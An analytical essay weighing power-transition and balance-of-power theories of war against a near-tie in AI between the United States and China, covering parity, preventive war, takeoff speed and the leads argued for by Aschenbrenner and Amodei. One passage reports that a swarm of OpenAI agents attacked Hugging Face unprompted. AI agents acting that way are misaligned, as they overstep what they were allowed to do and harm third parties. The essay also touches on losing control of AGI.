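# Power-transition and balance-of-power theories of war applied to a near-tie in AI between the United States and China

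## What parity, preponderance and a near-tie in AI mean

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether great powers are more likely to fight when they are about equally strong or when one is clearly ahead. They based their arguments on armies, steel output and national income, but the same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China lead AI development, both have nuclear weapons, and AI systems have begun to do part of the work of building better AI systems. If the two countries automate AI research at nearly the same time and remain nearly equal through the acceleration that may follow, would that make war between them more or less likely?

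People give opposite answers, partly because they disagree about how rulers behave and how well nuclear deterrence holds up, and partly because they mean different things by "ahead". A country can be ahead in wealth but behind in tanks, or ahead today but losing its lead. Its AI laboratories can have a three-month lead that turns out to matter a great deal or not at all.

### Two meanings of power

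Some political scientists define power as results, and others define it as resources. Robert Dahl took the first view, holding that one party has power over another to the extent that it can make the other do something it would not otherwise do. On this view, nobody can measure power until the contest is over. On the second view, power is the soldiers, weapons, factories and money that a state can draw on. John Mearsheimer takes this view in the chapter *Wealth and Power*, where he distinguishes latent power, chiefly wealth and population, from the military power that a state builds with it. He gives armies the most weight in military power because he thinks great powers win their wars mainly on the ground.

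Defining power as resources and defining it as results produce different rankings whenever the side with more resources loses. In June 1812 Napoleon sent 449,000 men into Russia against front-line armies of 211,000, and by Mearsheimer's account the French troops were also better. By the following January Napoleon had 93,000 left. The Russians had retreated towards Moscow, burning the country behind them, and weather and disease caused much of the remaining loss. If power means results, Russia must have been the more powerful state in 1812, which Mearsheimer finds implausible; the same reasoning would put North Vietnam above the United States. His more practical objection is that if only the outcome reveals who was powerful, power cannot help explain the outcome.

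A count of resources therefore indicates only each side's odds of winning. Equal resources do not guarantee an even fight. In 1940 the German army was roughly equal in size and strength to the British and French armies it routed. Mearsheimer uses this point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars break out in large part because states disagree about which is stronger, and that states able to judge the balance of power correctly would settle without fighting. Mearsheimer replies that a weaker state may judge the balance correctly and still think it can win.

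His objection is fair but limited. Two states that both expect to win a war are still in more danger than two that agree on which would win. AI could make that agreement harder to reach. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate.

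Even when power is measured by resources, the choice of measure can change which country looks stronger. Britain and Russia had similar gross national products between 1815 and 1914, but much of Russia's came from a huge peasantry that ate a good part of what it grew. British industry was far ahead, and Russia suffered crushing defeats in the Crimea and against Japan. Mearsheimer therefore measures latent power from 1816 to 1960 by iron and steel production and energy consumption, weighted equally, and uses gross national product only for later years. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley similarly criticizes present-day comparisons based on population and GDP because these are gross figures. He argues that subtracting a country's liabilities from its assets reveals weaknesses in countries such as China.

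*National Power After AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that technology can also change which measure of national power is the right one. Industrialisation made access to certain raw materials, and the capacity to use them, central to national power. Railways, for example, benefited countries that happened to be rich in the ingredients of steel. Machines that replace human mental work may bring a comparably large shift. If they do, today's rankings of national strengths may give weight to the wrong things.

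### Parity, preponderance and the two kinds of first strike

Parity is rough equality of power between two states. Writers on power transitions often count a challenger as equal when it has between 80 and 120 per cent of the leader's power. Preponderance is one state's clear superiority in power over its rival. A power transition is the period in which a rising state catches up with and overtakes the dominant one. Every transition passes through parity, but two states can also stay level for decades without either overtaking the other. The same writers also consider satisfaction, which can't be measured by counting resources and is how far a state accepts the existing international rules and its share of the benefits under them.

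People often confuse preventive and preemptive war in everyday speech. A state starts a preventive war to avoid facing a stronger rival later, and a preemptive war because it thinks an attack is imminent. A government that bombed a rival's data centres because it expected to be the weaker side in two years would be fighting a preventive war. If it launched missiles during a crisis because it believed the other side was about to launch its own, it would be fighting a preemptive war.

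The difference matters here because leaders may launch a preventive attack when they expect their position to worsen, even if nobody is threatening them. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argues that the strength of the motive depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, and how likely they think a later war is.

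### AGI, takeoff and a lead counted in months

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues use the most competent people as the standard, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. No one knows when AGI will arrive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since shortened quickly, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

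Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. AI systems help engineers write better AI software, which yields more capable systems, and those systems help with the next round. They may also help design better chips and manufacture more of them. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers.

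It is unclear how far the loop would run. More than half of the participants in the 2023 survey gave at least even odds that, once AI had overtaken people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Sceptics answer that new ideas must still go through procurement and production before they change anything, and that faster research does not by itself speed up shipbuilding.

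A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. That is a higher bar than preponderance, which the United States had over North Vietnam without prevailing. The term also describes power as results, because it is a claim about who would prevail. Officials can count a rival's data centres, but they can only estimate whether those data centres give it a decisive advantage over a state with nuclear missiles on submarines. Specialists who have tried to estimate this disagree sharply.

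A near-tie means that American and Chinese AI developers are at most months apart in capability. The size of the current gap is disputed. A near-tie does not necessarily imply a race, since two countries can reach similar capabilities without either having set out to beat the other. It is measured in time, whereas parity is a ratio of sizes, and how a gap in months translates into a ratio depends on the rate of growth.

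The same lag in time can mean parity or preponderance, depending on how fast AI capability grows. In a hypothetical case where a measure of capability doubles every twelve months, a follower three months behind has about 84 per cent of the leader's capability, which counts as parity under the 80 per cent rule. If capability doubles every month instead, the same three-month lag leaves the follower with one eighth of the leader's capability, and the leader is preponderant by this measure. Whether capability in a laboratory converts into national power at anything like that rate is a separate and harder question.

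The size of the gap may not be the right measure. Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* lists rank, gap and distance from the frontier as separate measures that might matter, depending on the field. Donald Trump treats rank as what matters when he says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. If he is right, being second by a week is as bad as being second by a year, whereas a week may be harmless if what matters is the gap.

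### Level, direction and expected change

Writers on war and the balance of power often confuse three things that can vary separately: the current level of the balance, the direction in which it is moving, and the change that leaders expect. Leaders act on their expectations whether or not they are correct.

Charles Doran's work on the "power cycle", the long rise and decline of a state's relative power, depends on distinguishing the present balance from the expected future one. *Confronting the Principles of the Power Cycle* starts from the ratio of a state's capability to that of the whole system. In this theory, a state's behaviour depends on both the ratio's current value and its projected change.

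Leaders' expectations about the balance of power can be wrong, as American expectations were during the Cold War. Mearsheimer recalls that American leaders worried about Soviet economic growth and were especially alarmed by Soviet scientific achievements, most famously the Sputnik satellite of 1957, because they saw signs that the Soviet Union's latent power might one day exceed their own. The United States was much richer at the time and remained so. AI could produce the opposite mistake. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, in which case the balance could shift quickly without anyone in government expecting it.

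Level and direction together give four cases.

| Case | What is happening | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and steady | Neither side is gaining on the other | The United States and the Soviet Union, in nuclear forces, late in the Cold War |
| Equal and crossing | The challenger is drawing level and passing | Britain and Germany, in industrial strength, before 1914 |
| Unequal and steady | One side leads and keeps its lead | Britain and the other European powers, in industrial strength, in the mid-nineteenth century |
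| Unequal and widening | The leader is pulling away | A state whose AI speeds up its own research faster than its rival's does (hypothetical) |

Each example holds only for the measure listed beside it. The Soviet Union, for example, matched the United States in nuclear forces but never came close in wealth. The table has no column for expected change because it can differ within any row. Two states may be equal, with the balance between them steady, while one is convinced that it will soon fall behind.

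A near-tie in AI could fall under any of the four cases. It would be equal and steady if both countries' systems improved at the same pace, perhaps because each side kept copying or stealing the other's discoveries. Some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The near-tie would be equal and crossing if the follower overtook the leader in the middle of takeoff, which might happen if the follower could build power stations and data centres faster.

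The two countries could also be unequal despite a near-tie in AI. They could have equally good AI models while one of them had many more chips to run them on, or a much stronger military. Slow procurement and production could keep that older inequality steady for years, whatever happened in the laboratories. If a head start of a few months compounded, as in the invented numbers above, the inequality would widen almost from the day takeoff began.

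No one could tell which of these was happening just from knowing that the laboratories were three months apart. The two governments might not know either, and they would have little time to find out. German industry took decades to overtake British industry, whereas a fast takeoff could move the United States and China from one row to another within a year or two. Leaders would then have to act on forecasts more than on measurements, so expected change deserves as much attention as the current balance.

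Theorists of war emphasise different parts of this scheme. Power-transition theorists see a high potential for conflict when a challenger reaches rough equality with the dominant state, especially when the challenger is dissatisfied, as Tammen, Kugler and Lemke summarise the view in *Power Transition Theory*. Balance-of-power theorists expect parity to favour peace because they think nobody can check a state with a preponderance of power (*The Balance of Power and War*, a course text). Because war is costly, bargaining theorists ask why two states would fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. They answer that the states may misjudge each other, or that a state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem.

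## Power-transition theory and the case for a clear lead

In his 1958 textbook *World Politics*, the political scientist A. F. K. Organski rejected the idea that an even balance of power keeps the peace. He thought that war was more likely when rival groups of states had similar political, economic and military strength, and that peace was safest when the countries that did well out of existing arrangements were much stronger than those that did badly. He expected the aggressor to come from a small group of strong, dissatisfied states.

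Organski and his former student Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), and Ronald Tammen, Kugler, Douglas Lemke and several others restated it in *Power Transitions* (2000). If the theory is right, a near-tie between the United States and China is dangerous and a clear American lead would be safer. Two of the best-known arguments for an American lead in AI reach the same conclusion without relying on Organski.

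### From growth to war

Power-transition theory starts with a state's internal sources of power. According to a University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions*, these are population, productivity and political capacity, meaning the state's coherence and stability. Population limits how many workers and soldiers a country can have, productivity is how much each worker produces, and political capacity determines how much of that output the government can use. Organski and Kugler estimated political capacity largely from tax collection, and in *The War Ledger* they measured power as gross national product adjusted for it. The adjustment helps account for cases such as Vietnam, where a poor state mobilised far more than its national income would suggest.

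These inputs grow at different speeds in different countries. A large, poor country that industrialises has a lot of room to catch up. Tammen and colleagues note that power-transition theorists forecast China's rise as early as 1958, when it was still very poor. China has roughly four times as many people as the United States, so it needs about a quarter of American productivity to match American output.

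Growth matters because it changes a country's place in the international order. Realists, who include most balance-of-power theorists, describe world politics as anarchy, with no authority above states. Tammen and colleagues instead describe a hierarchy. The dominant state, which has the largest share of power resources, is at the top. Below it are the great powers, which are its potential rivals but also help to run the system, followed by middle and small powers. Most great powers are content with this hierarchy. Occasionally, one that had little say in writing the rules grows quickly and concludes that it is getting less than its strength entitles it to.

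A challenger that dislikes the rules has to put up with them while it is weak, because it would lose a war over them. If it became much stronger than the dominant state, it could change the rules without fighting, since the dominant state would have little hope of winning. When the two are close in strength, both can reasonably hope to win. The challenger might gain something by force, and the dominant state still thinks it can refuse the challenger's demands.

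In power-transition theory, war becomes likely only when a challenger is both roughly equal to the leading state and dissatisfied. The United States overtook Britain without a war, which power-transition theorists usually attribute to Americans being broadly content with the order Britain had built. Even when both conditions hold, war is not certain, and Tammen and colleagues call the theory a probabilistic tool. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, note that people routinely compare China's rise with Germany's more than a century ago. Under this theory, however, a similar rise would not be enough to make war likely without similar dissatisfaction. Other scholars doubt the theory altogether. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, found little support for its main implications.

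### Who attacks, and when

Power-transition theorists agree more about when war is most likely than about how it would start. Organski originally thought the challenger would attack before it had overtaken the leader. This seems odd for a country whose position improves every year, since it could wait. Perhaps rapid success makes leaders impatient or overconfident, but that explanation relies more on psychology than on the distribution of power.

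In *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler moved the challenger's attack to after it overtakes the dominant state. Waiting until it is stronger makes more sense for the challenger, but it is then hard to explain why the dominant state let a hostile rival catch up instead of attacking while it could still win. Levy's work on preventive war deals with this temptation for a declining state to attack early. Power-transition theorists tend to reply that the dominant state likes the existing order and so does not want to upset it with a war, even as a rival catches up.

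Michael Beckley later proposed another timing in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), arguing that rising powers have lashed out when they realised they would not catch their rivals without drastic action.

The table applies each account to an AI near-tie, with China as the challenger.

| Account | Attacker | Timing | In an AI near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organski, 1958 | Challenger | Shortly before overtaking | China attacks while slightly behind |
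| Organski and Kugler, 1980 | Challenger | After overtaking | China takes the lead, then uses force |
| Levy | Declining leader | Before the challenger catches up | The United States attacks as China closes the gap |
| Beckley, 2023 | Rising power that has stalled | When it expects never to catch up | China attacks as the United States pulls away |

A clear and lasting American lead would remove the danger in the first three rows, but in the fourth row, the prospect of such a lead sets off the attack.

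Lemke argued that each region has its own hierarchy within the global one, with a dominant state and challengers. The power-transition mechanism can then cause wars between countries that will never compete for world leadership. A country can also hold a different position in each hierarchy. China is a challenger globally but by most measures the strongest state in East Asia, where the United States is an outsider with bases and allies. A dispute over rules in that region could therefore draw in the United States as the dominant global power, and AI might change the regional and global rankings at different times.

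### AI and the three inputs

*An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint from August 2026 that has not gone through peer review, argues that AI acts on the demographic, economic and political capacity from which power-transition theorists already derive national strength, so their theory is well suited to analyzing it. This differs from the approach of most writers on AI and national power, who treat AI as one more capability, like a better missile. The preprint is conceptual and does not forecast when China would draw level, but its scheme helps show what AI could change.

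Among the sources of national power, AI would change the role of population the most. Organski could forecast China's rise because China had so many potential workers. If AI systems can do the work of people, a country's effective workforce also depends on how many AI systems it can run, and so on its chips and electricity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one, and argues that more computing power means more AI researchers, more AI workers across the economy and, if needed, more of them in the military. Nobody knows how far that advantage would offset China's population, which is four times as large. China's population still matters a lot while AI systems need people to direct and check them, but it matters less as they come to need less help.

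History suggests that firms will take time to turn AI into higher output per worker. *Engines of Power* examines how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces, with electricity as its main case. It finds that the effects are broad but delayed, that they reach the military partly through productivity gains elsewhere in the economy, and that they favour militaries that can draw on a strong industrial base in the new technology. On this evidence, a country could lead in AI models for years before that lead added to its national power. Takeoff, which has no counterpart in the history of electricity, might shorten the delay, but factories would still need rebuilding and officers would still need to learn how to use the new machines.

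People discussing AI leave out political capacity more often than any other input to national power. Private companies own the most advanced American AI systems, so the systems' contribution to American power depends on whether the government can direct those companies, tax them or at least buy from them. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. In Organski and Kugler's terms, China's higher political capacity would then be making up for fewer resources. AI could also weaken a government's finances, for example if it displaced workers whose wages the government taxes and the resulting profits proved harder to tax.

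Adopting AI can also reduce a state's power. CSET's *National Power After AI* warns that the usual image of a race won by the fastest adopter leaves out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that adoption brings. A fast adopter might score well on population and productivity while becoming easier to sabotage.

### How long a crossing takes

If the challenger and the leader both grow at steady rates, the time the challenger spends inside the parity band, from 80 to 120 per cent of the leader's power, depends only on the difference between those rates. That time in years is the natural logarithm of 120/80, about 0.405, divided by the difference. A difference of 2 percentage points a year gives about 20 years, and a difference of 20 points gives about 2 years.

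| Difference in growth rates | From 80 to 100 per cent | From 100 to 120 per cent | Whole crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 11.2 years | 9.1 years | 20.3 years |
| 5 points a year | 4.5 years | 3.6 years | 8.1 years |
| 10 points a year | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 4.1 years |
| 20 points a year | 1.1 years | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |

A 20-point difference in growth between two large economies would be extraordinary, but some people expect AI to produce growth in that range. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth could plausibly reach the tens of percent a year once AI automates research and then physical labour. But if the American and Chinese economies both grew by 30 per cent a year, the ratio between their sizes would not change. One could overtake the other quickly only if it got the benefits of AI well before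 the other, or made much better use of them.

A faster power transition leaves less time for war to break out, but it may also make each year more dangerous. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two states near parity have a 1 per cent chance of war each year. The chance of at least one war is then about 18 per cent over a 20-year transition and about 2 per cent over a 2-year one. The 2-year transition is therefore safer unless its faster pace raises the yearly risk roughly tenfold, to a little under 10 per cent.

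A power transition that took only two years might not lead to war. Governments need time to decide on a war and prepare for it, and the whole transition would fit inside a single presidential term. Leaders also can't act on a change in the balance of power until they notice it, and they might notice only after the transition was over.

On the other hand, slow transitions give governments time to adjust and reduce the danger. The dominant state can give the challenger a bigger role in international institutions, the challenger can learn which demands will succeed, and both can get used to the new ranking. Very little of that would happen in two years. A leader who expects to be permanently behind within months also has a much stronger reason to act now. Organski had linked faster growth to greater danger, but Woosang Kim's 1989 study of major wars between 1816 and 1975 did not support that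 link. None of the transitions in that period was nearly as fast as the one in the bottom row of the table, so the study can't settle whether a fast AI transition would be more dangerous.

I would put more weight on the loss of time to adjust, because satisfaction matters so much in this theory and is slow to build.

### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest case for preponderance in AI. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligent systems compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to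 three years in AI could have the same effect. He thinks such a lead could even overcome nuclear deterrence, which is the most contested part of his argument.

He did not think the United States would have such a lead by default. In a decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and it could steal American algorithms or finished models because, in his view, the laboratories' security was poor. He therefore expected a serious Chinese effort and possibly a very close race.

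Aschenbrenner argues for a lead of about two years as much for safety as for military strength. Developers may need to stop for something like six months in the middle of takeoff to make sure they can control their systems, or to move much of their computing power from improving the systems to studying them. A country with a two-year lead has time to do this, but he thinks that with a two-month lead the United States would almost certainly race ahead without stopping.

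He considers a treaty to slow down together very unstable while the two countries are close. Arms control worked in the 1980s partly because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country could win by cheating with a secret crash programme. He would therefore make an offer to China only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

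This resembles the international order Organski described, in which a dominant state writes the rules. The challenger is too weak to overturn them, and its share of the benefits gives it some reason to be satisfied.

### Amodei in 2024 and in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar "entente" strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, limit its rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment, and build powerful AI first. It would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. More and more countries would join, until even the coalition's opponents found it better to accept its terms than to keep competing.

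By September 2026, Amodei had become much more worried about the speed of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models. His two reasons are that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it making their systems safe.

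His plan has three parts. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees. Anthropic has committed to doing this unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei still wants an American lead, and he says that coordinated pacing could gain time without sacrificing it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he still wants democracies to stay ahead of China. The main change is in the lead's purpose. In 2024 it was a way to win concessions from rivals, and in 2026 it also gives those in the lead time to work on safety, much as Aschenbrenner had suggested. Amodei also says that his steps need not happen strictly in order, which leaves room for talks with China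 before anyone has won, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind the United States, much less than Aschenbrenner's two years. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American models and from methods that American laboratories have already proved. A Chinese laboratory that depends on new American models will slow down somewhat when American laboratories do, so the United States could slow its own development and keep more of its lead than it would if the full length of the slowdown were subtracted.

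This helps Amodei's case but also complicates power-transition theory. Organski and his successors treat each country's growth as mostly internal. In AI, the follower's growth depends partly on the leader's, so a leader that speeds up may also speed up its challenger.

### From near-parity to preponderance

Power-transition theory supports the end state that Aschenbrenner and Amodei want, a clear lead. In a passage that appears in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, Joshua Goldstein describes Organski's view that peace is most likely when one nation or coalition predominates so clearly that a challenge is impractical. Because the predominant power can be a coalition, this view fits Amodei's entente well. Goldstein also draws the policy implication that "erosion of American predominance should be resisted".

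But advice to resist the erosion of predominance is meant for a dominant state that is still well ahead. A near-tie in AI might mean that the United States had already lost that position, or was about to, and would have to regain it by pulling away from a rival of almost equal strength. Suppose China had 95 per cent of American power and the United States began to grow 20 percentage points a year faster. China would drop below 80 per cent after about 10 months. With a difference of 2 points, it would take more than eight years. Throughout that time, the two countries would remain in the range where Organski expected war to be most likely, and Chinese leaders would see their chances getting worse.

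Power-transition theorists have said little about this situation because they mostly study challengers that are gaining. They treat a challenger that falls behind as no longer likely to start a war. That may be adequate when a country can hope to recover from a slow decade in the next one. Organski and Kugler found that even countries defeated in major wars usually returned to their expected level of power within 15 to 20 years. Aschenbrenner expects the loser in AI to fall behind for good, which gives it a far stronger reason to fight before that happens. He acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will at first be tremendous, because each side will want to disable its rival's computing clusters before the rival pulls irreversibly ahead.

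Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal he would offer once American victory is clear. But China would have to trust an American promise not to interfere just as the United States was becoming strong enough to break it. This is the commitment problem, although in bargaining theory the state whose promise can't be trusted is usually the rising one, not the dominant one. Elsewhere in the same essay, Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using its power to crush opposition. He is thinking mainly of dictators, but a Chinese official has no reason to assume that the United States would be an exception.

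The deal also can't prevent an attack that comes before the United States offers it. If Chinese leaders can see an American victory approaching, they have to decide what to do while the United States is still waiting to be sure of winning. Offering terms earlier might help, but the United States would give up the bargaining position that Aschenbrenner wants.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it should lead in, by how much and for how long. He points out that manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter, and that a small advantage in AI models does not explain how one country would come to dominate another. Organski would probably have agreed, since he measured the power of whole countries. A near-tie between laboratories is less alarming than it looks if the United States is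 already preponderant in the capabilities that matter, and a better model won't by itself restore American preponderance if China is at parity in them.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente is against American security interests, because he expects a race to AGI to end with nobody in control of the AGI. If he is right, the winner does not become the dominant state in Organski's sense, and power-transition theory no longer applies.

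Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, complains that Amodei sorts the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. Power-transition theorists instead distinguish between satisfied and dissatisfied states. A contented autocracy at parity worries them less than a resentful democracy would. On their account, the United States could also lower the risk of war at parity by making China more content with the international order, which Aschenbrenner leaves until after the race. Trying to win the race may make China less content. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described even Amodei's plan to slow down as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. If Chinese leaders believe that about a proposal for restraint, an open American drive for preponderance would probably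 leave them more dissatisfied in the months when the two countries were still close enough in power to fight.

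## Balance-of-power theory and the case for a near-tie

Balance-of-power theorists would expect complaints about American hegemony like the Global Times's. They think any state has reason to fear a much stronger one, whatever its stated intentions, because no higher authority can hold it to its word. Contrary to Organski, they conclude that great powers are safest when each is strong enough to stop the other. By this reasoning, a near-tie in AI would be better for peace than a clear American lead.

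Hans Morgenthau set out the classic modern version of balance-of-power theory in *Politics Among Nations* (1948). States compete for power, and when one of them threatens to become too strong, the others build up their forces or band together against it. The main purpose of the balance was to keep states independent, with peace second, and European states fought long wars against Louis XIV and Napoleon to preserve it. People who appeal to the balance of power may therefore mean either that no state will dominate or that there will be no war, and a near-tie in AI could prevent domination but still end in war.

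### Why equality should deter

According to balance-of-power theory, equality prevents war because neither state is likely enough to win for an attack to be worthwhile. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the attacker, defeat gains it nothing, and it loses 60 by fighting whether or not it wins. A state with a 90 per cent chance of winning gains 30 on average by attacking, whereas a state with even odds loses 10.

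The result depends heavily on the cost of fighting. If the war costs only 40, a state with even odds expects to gain 10 by attacking. In this example, parity deters only if the war costs more than half of what victory is worth, and AI could change both the cost of war and the value of victory. A nuclear war would cost more than almost any victory could be worth. But the people ordering a cyberattack on a rival's data centres might expect it to cost little, and they would value victory very highly if they expected the winner in AI to stay ahead for good.

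Balance-of-power theorists argue that preponderance leads both the stronger and the weaker state to act in ways that can cause war. The stronger state can get its way by force without unacceptable losses, so it is tempted to try. Knowing this, the weaker state arms, looks for allies and perhaps builds nuclear weapons, and the stronger state may take these precautions as signs of hostility. Balance-of-power theorists therefore worry most about any state that is able to use force successfully, whereas power-transition theorists worry most about a state with a grievance.

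### Waltz's preference for two powers

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its most systematic form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He set aside the ambitions of particular rulers and asked how states would behave if they wanted to survive and had nobody to protect them. He concluded that they would tend to balance against the strongest state, and that balances of power would keep forming even if no government tried to create one.

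Waltz distinguished external balancing, in which a state gains allies or draws them away from its rival, from internal balancing, in which it builds up its own economy and armed forces. He considered external balancing less reliable. Before 1914, Germany depended so much on Austria-Hungary that it could not let its ally be defeated, so Austria's quarrel with Serbia drew Germany in. In the 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would take on the burden of stopping Hitler.

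A system with two great powers avoids most of this, because neither has an ally whose loss would be a disaster. The balance between Washington and Moscow hardly changed when China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 or when France left NATO's military command in 1966. Each superpower relied mainly on what it could build itself, and each watched the other constantly. Waltz admitted that two such rivals tend to overreact, as the United States did in Vietnam, but he thought this was a lesser evil than the miscalculations he expected among several powers. Waltz (2000) again called competition among several powers more complicated, because states are less certain of one another's capabilities.

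The number of pairs of powers that could quarrel also rises quickly, from one pair among two powers to ten among five. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, used this argument to predict trouble in Europe after the Cold War. If both superpowers withdrew, he expected five major powers there (Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy), with more chances for one to misjudge another's strength or resolve.

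Mearsheimer's evidence was the peace Europe had enjoyed since 1945. The two world wars had killed about 50 million Europeans. The only two European conflicts in the 45 years that followed, in Hungary in 1956 and Cyprus in 1974, had killed probably no more than 15,000. He attributed the peace to there being only two dominant powers, their rough military equality and their large nuclear arsenals. He said that all three mattered substantially but that he could not state their relative importance precisely.

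The three causes overlapped for most of the Cold War, which makes it very hard to apply the lesson to AI. If nuclear weapons were the main cause of the peace, a near-tie in AI would add little safety, and an American lead would take little away as long as the weapons still deterred. The peace was also limited to Europe. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where millions died. The decades since 1990 haven't really tested Mearsheimer's prediction either, because NATO survived and American troops stayed in Europe.

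Waltz claimed that two-power systems are the most stable, but Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* that Waltz changed what he meant by stability. In 1964 Waltz meant that a system lasts and that its members adjust to change peacefully. By 1979 he meant only that it lasts, and in 1993 he wrote that he had been wrong to conflate peace with stability. A system could therefore be very stable in his later sense and still have many wars.

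### Why rivals may not accept a tie

Even if a near-tie is safer for both countries, neither may want to stay in one. Morgenthau argued that because no government can measure the balance exactly, each wants a margin of safety in case it has underestimated its rival. Both then aim for superiority, and each sees the other's margin as a threat. AI should make this worse because its capabilities are hard to measure.

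Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers seek as much power as they can get because the strongest state is the safest. On this view, often called offensive realism, a state that could become dominant would be foolish to stop at equality. Waltz, by contrast, thought that a state seeking too much power usually provokes others to combine against it and ends up less secure.

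Waltz's advice makes sense if other countries have time to combine against the leader. If an AI takeoff were so fast that one country could win before anyone responded, Mearsheimer's reasoning would be more persuasive, and leaders who accepted it would try to break the tie. Mearsheimer can therefore be cited on both sides, because he argues that equality between great powers helps keep the peace but that great powers don't willingly settle for it.

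### Balancing at the speed of takeoff

Governments can form alliances quickly. Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact in August 1939 after a few weeks of serious negotiation. But an ally helps a state only if it has something the state lacks. China's closest partners, such as Russia, have few advanced AI chips and no frontier AI laboratories, so a new treaty would add little to China's AI capability.

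American alliances matter much more. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and Washington has used these relationships to limit what China can buy. In AI, alliances may therefore help the leader stay ahead more than they help the follower catch up, the reverse of what balance-of-power theorists usually expect.

That leaves internal balancing. The times in this table are rough estimates for a determined government.

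| What the follower could do | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips from serving customers to AI research | Weeks | The leader can do the same |
| Pool chips owned by different companies | Weeks to months | Companies may resist, and their systems may not work well together |
| Copy methods or steal a finished model | Weeks to months | The follower still needs chips to run and improve it |
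| Build data centres and power stations | Months to years | The follower may not be able to get enough chips |
| Build advanced chip factories | Several years | Export controls restrict the necessary machines |

If takeoff lasted a year, a follower would have time to redirect and pool its chips and to copy the leader, but not to build a chip industry. Redirecting chips could still help a good deal. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China. On that estimate, if China used 90 per cent of its computing power for AI research and the United States used 10 per cent, both would be using the same amount. But the United States could then raise its share to 20 per cent, and China could add almost nothing in response because it would already be using nearly all it had.

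So a follower in a fast takeoff could respond internally, but mostly by using what it had already built. Stealing a model may be its best chance of catching up. If that failed, it might try to slow the leader down, for example by threatening to sabotage its data centres.

### Whether one dominant power keeps the peace

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, realists had to explain a world with only one great power. By Monteiro's figures, the United States accounted for close to half of the world's military spending, and its defence research and development budget alone equalled 80 per cent of China's entire defence spending. Waltz expected other great powers to rise and restore a balance. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argues that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American disengagement.

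Wohlforth thought that American power removed one of the main causes of earlier great-power wars, the rivalry over who leads the international system. No other state could hope to win such a contest, so none would start one. The United States could also reassure its allies and contain local disputes, and the other major powers would feel less need to arm against each other. As long as they stood to lose a great deal by opposing the United States, most states would prefer to go along with it.

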